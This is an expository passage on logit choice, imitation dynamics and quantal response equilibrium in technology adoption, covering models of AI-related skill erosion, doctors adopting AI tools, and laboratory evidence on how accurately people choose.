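Paarporn's model in *The madness of people* shows how much the choice rule can matter. People share a resource, and each either limits their use or doesn't. In the numerical example, the resource recovers only while more than 55.6% of people limit their use, and when it is plentiful, everyone is better off using it freely.

If people imitate, the resource collapses and restraint disappears. Under the logit rule, the outcome depends on β:

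- Below 0.37, choices are so close to random that too few people show restraint, and the resource collapses.
- Between 0.37 and 5.7, restraint settles at 55.6% and the resource survives. It stands at 50% of its maximum when β = 2 and at 57% when β = 5.
- Between 5.7 and about 7.8, restraint and the resource cycle. Near the top of this range, some starting points lead to collapse instead.
- Above about 7.8, the resource collapses.

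Imitation also has a point where both the payoffs and the resource are in balance, but it is unstable. Near it, a small rise in restraint makes restraint more attractive, and imitators amplify the change. In the logit dynamic, the term −x damps such changes because people keep reconsidering their choices regardless of what others do. This damping keeps the balance point stable until β reaches 5.7. Imitators have no such damping at any intensity, so treating them as logit choosers with a particular β would be a mistake.

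### Two models of skill erosion

Several models from 2026 use imitation to study the adoption of artificial intelligence. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who work without AI receive a payoff proportional to their skill. AI users receive a fixed benefit, minus a crowding penalty that grows as their outputs become more alike. Skill improves with practice and erodes with reliance on AI. People copy each other by the Fermi rule and also switch spontaneously at a rate m.

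If everyone's skill stays close to the average, the gain from using AI in a steady state is

g = b_a − b_h + Γx,

where b_a is the benefit of AI, b_h is the value of fully skilled work, and Γ is the effect of skill erosion minus the effect of crowding. Frigerio and colleagues find that a low-use and a high-use state can both be stable only if Γ > 8m.

This gain depends on the payoffs and the way skills change, not on the choice rule, so we can also use it in the logit rule. Two stable states are then possible only if βΓ > 4. In the paper's example, b_h = 1, Γ = 0.75 and m = 0.002, and both states are stable when b_a is between 0.325 and 0.925. Under logit choice, the range is 0.30 to 0.95 at β = 100, narrows to 0.54 to 0.71 at β = 10, and vanishes when β falls to 5.3. Lock-in can therefore occur without imitation, but only if people choose fairly accurately.

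Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies a similar model in which people copy others with a probability linear in the payoff difference. Fully skilled work has a payoff of 1, and using AI has a payoff of b. Without crowding or random exploration, AI use can spread from a few users to experts only if b > 1. If there are no AI users, experts never start using AI, however large b is.

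Neither of these results holds under logit choice. At b = 0.6, the steady-state gain is x − 0.4 if everyone has average skill, the same as for the digital wallet. A population of experts therefore ends up with 94% using AI at β = 5, but 2.2% at β = 10. Random exploration changes the imitation model in the same direction. Lambiotte finds that experts adopt at about b = 0.82 when people explore in 2% of their revisions.

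Returning to independent work depends even more on imitation. In Lambiotte's model, people who have lost their skill return because they see skilled people doing well and copy them, although they then earn only what their own eroded skill is worth. Some persist long enough to relearn, and others copy them in turn. With the paper's default values, the population returns if b is below 0.32, or below 0.49 if relearning is twice as fast. Logit choosers instead judge independent work by their own skill. If everyone's skill is again treated as average, a population that relies on AI at b = 0.3 stays locked in when β is above 11. Lock-in is easier to escape under imitation here because people overestimate what they would earn by working independently.

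Lambiotte also shows that two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can end in opposite states. In one setting, a non-user's skill counts about three times as much towards a return as the same amount of skill in an AI user, because people copy the non-users' success. Under the logit rule, users and non-users reconsider in the same way, so it doesn't matter at first who has the skill. Suppose 70% of the population uses AI, and 60% is fully skilled while the rest have no skill. At b = 0.6 and β = 10, about 41% of those who reconsider choose AI, so use starts to fall regardless of who has the skill.

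The choice rule also affects how long a temporary advantage must last to have a permanent effect. Lambiotte temporarily raises b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. With 2% exploration, high use persists if the advantage lasts about 16 units of time, or four months if people reconsider weekly. With 0.5% exploration, the advantage must last about 24 units, partly because there are fewer early users to copy. For logit choosers with β = 10, between 2 and 2.5 units are enough if skill changes at the same speed and everyone has average skill. Under both rules, a temporary discount can have permanent effects, but a regulator who relied on the imitation model could greatly overestimate the time available to respond.

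### Doctors who adopt only partly

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) applies replicator dynamics to doctors who can reject an AI tool, use it for their own convenience, or reorganise their work around it. Software that writes up consultations, for example, saves each doctor time, but a clinic can see more patients only if enough doctors change their schedules and the booking system changes too. Until then, a doctor who reorganises loses more than they gain.

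Universal partial use and universal reorganisation are both stable in this model, with a tipping point between them. Universal rejection is also a rest point, but only because there are no users to copy. Logit choosers would leave it immediately, since partial use has a higher payoff than rejection.

The trap would persist under logit choice at a large β, because universal partial use is a strict Nash equilibrium. At a lower β, doctors might escape. For example, if reorganising is worse than partial use by 0.5 and β = 4, about 12% of the doctors who use the tool at all would still reorganise. If that is enough to pass the tipping point, the trap disappears without a subsidy.

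Ercole also assumes that the cost of reorganising falls while enough doctors take part and doesn't rise again afterwards. Failed attempts can therefore make later ones easier under either rule. How long an attempt must last depends on how quickly doctors respond.

Ercole justifies the replicator with evidence that doctors observe their colleagues and revise their own practice accordingly. This evidence makes imitation plausible, but it doesn't rule out logit choice. A doctor who knows the payoffs would also reorganise more readily when colleagues do, because the clinic then works better for those who have reorganised. A clinic where no one has tried the tool would be a better test. If doctors there start using it without seeing anyone else do so, they aren't only imitating.

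## How does logit compare with other quantal response models, and which fits observed choices?

Logit is one of many rules under which people choose better options more often, but not always. To fit such rules to data, economists usually assume that everyone's choices have settled, which leads to the quantal response equilibrium of McKelvey and Palfrey. In one set of laboratory experiments, people avoided mistakes with large payoff losses more than those with small ones, as logit implies, but another experiment found deviations that logit does not explain. Estimates of the rationality parameter β change with the stakes and with experience. A single adoption share contains very little information about β.

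### Quantal response equilibrium

A quantal response function gives the probability that a player chooses each option, given the expected payoffs, which depend on what the other players do. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone responds noisily to the payoffs that everyone's noisy choices produce. Players therefore make mistakes but have correct expectations about how often others make them.

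In the adoption game, suppose that everyone adopts independently with the same probability p. In a large population the adoption share is then very close to p, so the gain is g(p), and the equilibrium condition under the logit rule is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βg(p))).

This is the condition for a logit equilibrium, so the rest points of the logit dynamic are the symmetric quantal response equilibria of a large population.

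If the gain is linear in the share of users, the symmetric equilibrium is the same for any population size, because the average gain depends only on the average share. For example, suppose two people each gain 0.6 from using the digital wallet if the other uses it and lose 0.4 if not. At β = 5, each uses it with probability 93.6% in the symmetric equilibrium, which is also the equilibrium share of users in a city of a million.

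With other gains, population size can matter a great deal. *Airdrop Games* (Georganas, Kiayias and Penna, 2025) gives an example in which ten people each receive a token from a new blockchain system. The token is worth $10 if at least five of them contribute to the system and nothing otherwise, and contributing costs $1. A person gains $9 by contributing if exactly four others do, and loses $1 in every other case. With β = 1 per dollar, each person has a 62% chance of contributing in the symmetric logit equilibrium. In a very large population with the same 50% threshold, one person's contribution almost never decides whether the threshold is met, so contributing just loses $1 and only 27% of people contribute.

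Quantal response equilibrium is static, so it doesn't distinguish stable rest points from unstable ones. At β = 10, the wallet has symmetric equilibria at 2.2%, 33% and 99.8%, but a population would drift away from 33% after the smallest disturbance. The logit dynamic also explains how people could come to expect the right payoffs. They respond only to current payoffs, which stay the same once the share stops changing.

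### Five rules and one gain

Suppose that adopting has a payoff of 2 and abstaining a payoff of 1, and that each rule has the noise level at which 73.1% of people adopt, as under logit with β = 1. The rules then predict different adoption rates if both payoffs double, or if both rise by 10.

| Rule | Payoffs 2 and 1 | Payoffs 4 and 2 | Payoffs 12 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 73.1% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
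| Probit | 73.1% | 89.1% | 73.1% |
| Luce power rule | 73.1% | 73.1% | 53.1% |
| Constant error | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| M equilibrium | at least 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |

Logit and probit are hard to tell apart at these gains, but they differ more when the gain from choosing correctly is larger. At a gain of 5, people with logit noise choose wrongly about once in 150 decisions, and people with probit noise about once in 970. An experiment would need thousands of high-stakes decisions to detect the difference.

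Under the Luce power rule, people choose each option in proportion to its payoff raised to some power, here 1.44, so only the ratio of the payoffs matters. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, derive this rule from random shocks that multiply the payoffs instead of adding to them. They argue that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. But the rule is awkward for adoption because abstaining often pays nothing. Everyone would then adopt if adopting paid even a cent, and the rule is undefined if adopting loses money.

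Under constant error, 26.9% of people choose the worse option however much they lose by it.

M equilibrium, which Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed, has no noise parameter. It requires only that people choose the option they believe is better more often, and that their beliefs, even if inaccurate, rank the options correctly. It therefore predicts a range of choice frequencies instead of a single number.

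### Can quantal response equilibrium fail to fit?

If a modeller may choose any distribution for the shocks, a quantal response model can fit any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 as an equilibrium of any game. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved this in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, even for shocks with a mean of zero. The result still holds if the shocks must either be independent across options or have the same distribution for every option. The model rules out some choice probabilities only if the shocks must satisfy both conditions or some other restriction.

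Goeree and colleagues show that without restrictions on the payoff shocks, nearly everyone could choose the worse option. Their example is similar to this one. Suppose adopting is better by 1, but only 10% of people adopt. This can happen if abstaining carries a shock of +2 nine times out of ten and −18 once in ten. The shock averages zero, and people abstain whenever it is +2.

Such shocks look contrived if they represent errors, but not if they represent differences in taste. For example, a hearing aid might be worth 19 to one person in ten and −1 to everyone else, so only 10% of people want it even though its average gain is 1.

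Goeree and colleagues reply by restricting the response function directly. In their regular quantal response equilibrium, people choose every option with positive probability, these probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs, people choose an option more often when its payoff rises, and they choose a better option more often than a worse one. The last axiom, monotonicity, rules out the example above. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people violate it.

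That defence is reasonable in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. In field data, a modeller who used the average gain from hearing aids would see a violation of monotonicity even if everyone had chosen correctly. Monotonicity in the field is therefore partly an assumption about how well the modeller's payoffs capture people's reasons.

It also fails more easily with three options. Goeree and colleagues consider payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 with normally distributed shocks, whose variance is 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. People then choose the worst option about 26% of the time and almost never choose the middle one. (The paper gives about one half instead of 26%, which would require a much larger variance.) An untested product might well have a wider spread of shocks than two familiar ones. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) likewise argues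 that assuming independent shocks with identical distributions can produce predictions far from observed behaviour.

The four axioms can rule out most combinations of choice probabilities. In one version of matching pennies, Row wins if the two players' choices match and Column wins if they don't. Each win pays 1 and each loss costs 1, except that Row gets 9 for matching on Up and Left. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time, because Row's probabilities only have to keep Column indifferent. In any regular equilibrium, Row plays Up more than half the time, and Column plays Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only 16.7% of possible combinations satisfy both conditions. Goeree and colleagues cite several experiments in which players responded to their own payoffs in this way.

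For technology adoption, the axioms rule out much less. In a symmetric equilibrium of the wallet game, a majority adopts exactly when adopting is better, so the share of adopters must be at most 40% or at least 50%. Logit is hardly more restrictive if we can choose β freely, because some value of β produces any given share below 40% or from 50% up. A good fit to one adoption share is therefore almost no evidence for logit. Haile and colleagues similarly warn that logit may have "limited bite" in symmetric games with two options.

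The logit dynamic rules out some lasting outcomes that the equilibrium concept allows. An equilibrium wallet share between 17.6% and 40% can only be a critical mass, which is unstable, so a population that stays at 30% for years would contradict the model at every β. A single observation of 30% would not, because the share might still be changing.

Haile and colleagues favour tests that compare different games. If the shocks have the same distribution in two games, and an option's payoff relative to the alternative is higher in the second, people must choose it more often there. The test uses payoffs calculated from observed behaviour, so the researcher doesn't have to predict the new equilibrium. Suppose a navigation app cuts its fee and gains users, and the extra crowding offsets part of the benefit. As long as the gain from adopting is still larger than before, a larger fraction of the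 people who reconsider should adopt. If that fraction doesn't rise, either the model is wrong or the distribution of shocks has changed.

Requiring the same β for everyone also makes the model easier to reject. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that logit with one β for both players did not fit their asymmetric two-option games and proposed a separate β for each player. The same issue would arise for a wallet with shops on one side and customers on the other.

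### Are costly mistakes rarer?

In the experiment reported in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016), 96% of decisions were best responses to what others had just done. As logit predicts, subjects deviated less often when deviating meant a larger loss in payoff. Deviation rates also varied between individuals and with past payoffs, in a pattern that suggests trial and error.

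*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) appears to describe the same experiments in more detail. There were 260 participants in 13 groups of 20. Each group sat at computers linked in a ring-shaped network, and each participant chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. Participants earned one unit for each of their four neighbours who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their assigned colour, which was red for half the group and blue for the other half. They saw only their neighbours' choices from the previous round and knew nothing about anyone else's payoffs.

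Fitting the logit rule to all decisions gave β = 1.5 per unit, with a standard error of 0.02. At that value, a person makes a mistake 18% of the time when it would lower their payoff by one unit, but only 1.1% of the time when it would lower their payoff by three units, a difference that a constant error rate can't reproduce.

In the first of their two studies, each person had two neighbours of each type. If everyone started with their own colour and then always chose the best response, nobody would switch. But with a bonus of one unit, all three groups soon agreed on a single colour, because a few deviations were enough to make switching worthwhile for the neighbours. With a bonus of three units, the colours stayed mixed in all three groups until the end. The logit model predicted both results. A population can therefore end up far from the outcome of exact best response even when 96% of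 choices are best responses.

These group outcomes are weaker evidence for logit in particular. With the smaller bonus, two well-placed deviations in the same round can start the switch. If people deviated 4% of the time regardless of how much payoff they lost, such a pair would occur about once every 30 rounds. Mäs and Helbing also found that the model's predictions hardly depended on the exact β.

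*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) reached a less favourable conclusion. The experiment split 240 people into 12 sessions of 20, each lasting 200 rounds. Everyone chose between two options and did better the more people chose the same one, but each session had two groups, which preferred to coordinate on different options. After each round, participants learned how many people had chosen each option. More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round.

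Logit choice depends only on the difference in payoffs, so the model predicts that people deviate less often as the payoff to the best response rises and more often as the payoff to the alternative rises. Lim and Neary found the first effect in their pooled data but not the second, and no single session showed statistically significant evidence of both. They conclude that deviations don't fit the logit model.

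The effects of the two payoffs are hard to separate in this game, however. In the first treatment, as the number of others choosing a group's preferred option rises from 10 to 18, the payoff from that option rises from 0.300 to 0.540, and the payoff from the other falls from 0.204 to 0.023. For a given group and best response, a higher payoff from the best response therefore always means a larger loss from deviating. A regression can separate the two effects only by comparing different groups, best responses or treatments, so the result is weaker evidence against logit than it first appears.

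Lim and Neary also found that people mostly deviated towards the option their own group preferred. When the best response was the option that Group A preferred, members of Group A deviated 1% to 7% of the time, depending on the treatment, and members of Group B 18% to 35%. Logit can account for part of this difference because, in the first treatment, once everyone has settled on that option, deviating lowers the payoff of a member of Group A by 0.57 but that of a member of Group B by only 0.33.

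A more serious problem is that deviations persist. People who deviated in one round deviated in the next round 46% to 56% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for people who had chosen the best response. Lim and Neary still found this link in every session after controlling for payoffs. If people drew new shocks in every round, a past deviation wouldn't help predict the next one. Lasting differences in taste could explain the persistence, but so could strategy. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome.

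Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little evidence that deviations clustered in time. This may be because their participants didn't know that others had opposing interests, while Lim and Neary's participants knew both groups' payoffs and could hope that others would notice a protest. If so, logit is a better model of private decisions, such as whether to install a navigation app, than of public contests between rival standards, where holding out can influence others.

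More recent evidence comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either claim the larger part of a growing sum or pass. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) uses a model in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they carry out. Adding quantal response to this model improved the fit in every class of games (p < 0.001), so noise that depends on payoffs helps to explain behaviour even when the model doesn't assume correct expectations. Differences in reasoning also contributed to the results. In a logit model that assumes correct expectations, a low estimate of β may therefore reflect mistaken beliefs.

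### What adoption data can identify

Suppose we observe which people reconsider and what they choose. For the wallet, let J be the value in euros of having everyone else use it, and let c be the running cost. Among the people who reconsider, the log-odds of adopting are then

β(Jx − c) = βJ·x − βc.

The log-odds of adoption are linear in the adoption share, with slope βJ and intercept −βc. Halving β and doubling both J and c leaves both unchanged. A wallet with β = 5, J = 1 and c = 0.4 therefore has the same adoption path from every starting share as one with β = 2.5, J = 2 and c = 0.8, and no amount of data on adoption paths can distinguish them.

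To separate β from the payoffs, we need a payoff change of known size. If a €2 fee cut raises adoption among those who reconsider from 40% to 55% while the share of users stays the same, the log-odds rise by 0.61, so β is about 0.30 per euro.

A single resting share identifies even less. With J = 1, the wallet settles at 80% if β = 3.47 and c = 0.4, and also if β = 2.31 and c = 0.2. Launch data would distinguish these cases, because 20% of the first people to reconsider adopt when β = 3.47 and 39% when β = 2.31.

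The resting share also doesn't show whether people affect each other's choices. In the first three rows of the next table, β is 3.47 and the gain at 80% adoption is 0.4. The last row replaces logit with a constant error rate and keeps the first row's fixed gain. All four populations settle at 80%, but they respond very differently to a new fee of 0.1.

| Population | Gain before the fee | Share before | Share after |
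|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of other users | 0.4 | 80% | 74% |
| Crowding | 1.2 − x | 80% | 76% |
| Network benefits | x − 0.4 | 80% | 50% |
| Constant error of 20% | 0.4 | 80% | 80% |

Observing the population for longer doesn't always help, because other things may change too. Suppose a technology has no network benefits, β is 5, and improvements slowly raise the gain from −0.4 to 0.4. The share of users and the fraction of reconsidering people who adopt then both rise from 12% to 88%. The log-odds rise by 4 while the share rises by 0.76, so the slope of log-odds against share is 5.3. A researcher who overlooked the improvements would conclude that this technology has network benefits about as strong as the wallet's.

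If we see only the share of adopters and not who reconsiders, slow revision can also look like noise. Suppose people in one population reconsider snow tyres once a month and decide by tossing a coin (β = 0), while people in another reconsider every two months and always choose snow tyres, the better option (infinite β). Starting from no users, adoption after 0.2 months is 9.1% in the first population and 9.5% in the second. Adoption eventually reaches 50% in the first and 100% in the second, but early sales data would hardly distinguish them.

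Crowding makes β particularly hard to estimate from average behaviour, because it keeps participation close to the Nash equilibrium over a wide range of β. In the participation experiment by Dindo and Tuinstra, groups of seven repeatedly chose whether to join a project. Average participation was about 57%, and the Nash equilibrium was about 58%. Fitting a symmetric logit equilibrium to 57% gives a β of 0.32 per point of payoff. But with 2,100 choices, the standard error of the average is about 1.1 percentage points, even if we treat all choices as independent. One standard error below 57%, the fitted β is about 0.13. One standard error above, participation exceeds the Nash equilibrium and no β fits. Individual choices at different payoffs, like those of Mäs and Nax, are much more useful for estimating β.

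### Does an estimate carry over to other situations?

A single distribution of shocks often doesn't fit choices across different games. Haile and colleagues note that most studies estimate a new parameter for each treatment, so they don't test whether one distribution fits them all. Of the studies they cite that kept the distribution fixed, one explained how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players claim money and the lower claim earns a bonus. But a formal test in another study rejected a fixed distribution, and in a third, it predicted behaviour poorly across different games. Several of the researchers suggest that the noise grows with the payoffs.

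Experiments with large changes in stakes support this. Goeree and colleagues report that when Laury and Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred, choices became no less variable. The Luce power rule therefore fitted better than logit with a fixed β.

The experiment by Mäs and Helbing shows how poorly a logit estimate can apply outside the setting where it was measured. The computer picked three rounds for payment and paid two Swiss francs for each unit earned in them, so β = 1.5 per unit is 0.75 per franc in a paid round. If this value held outside the experiment, a person would miss a gain of 20 francs only three times in ten million decisions, which is far too few errors for a real decision such as choosing a phone contract. Because only three of the 150 rounds were paid, the same estimate is 37.5 per franc of expected earnings, which implies even fewer errors.

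Differences between people can also make β seem to depend on the stakes. Suppose half the population has β = 1 and half has β = 5, and a researcher fits a single β to their average behaviour:

| Gain | Average adoption | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.0% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 1.2 |

The fitted β falls as the gain rises, even though each individual's β stays the same. When the gain is large, the careful half makes almost no mistakes, so almost all the mistakes come from the other half.

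Reporting β with the size of the payoffs makes estimates easier to compare. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits logit choice to language models playing games, multiplies β by the average difference between the best and worst payoffs in a decision. It also notes that a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, affects choices in the same way as 1/β, so the estimate reflects both the model's preferences and its temperature.

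People may choose differently in games with identical payoffs, depending on which other games they might have faced. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021) found that how often participants coordinated depended systematically on the range of games from which the experimenters drew each one. It proposes that this happens because people adapt their limited mental resources to the situations they expect. A β estimated when all wallets charge similar fees might therefore not apply once fees vary widely.

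In Lim and Neary's sessions, deviations also became rarer as people gained experience over the 200 rounds. Part of this decline would happen even at a constant β, because deviating lowers a person's payoff by more once most people have settled on the same option. But the decline remained in the pooled data after Lim and Neary allowed for payoffs, which suggests that people also became more accurate.

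For a new technology, the timing of such learning can determine whether it takes hold. If people's β rises from 5 to 10 before the wallet has passed its critical mass, adoption falls back, as it does when a planner removes added noise too early. An estimate of β from only the launch or only the mature market would not show when β changed.
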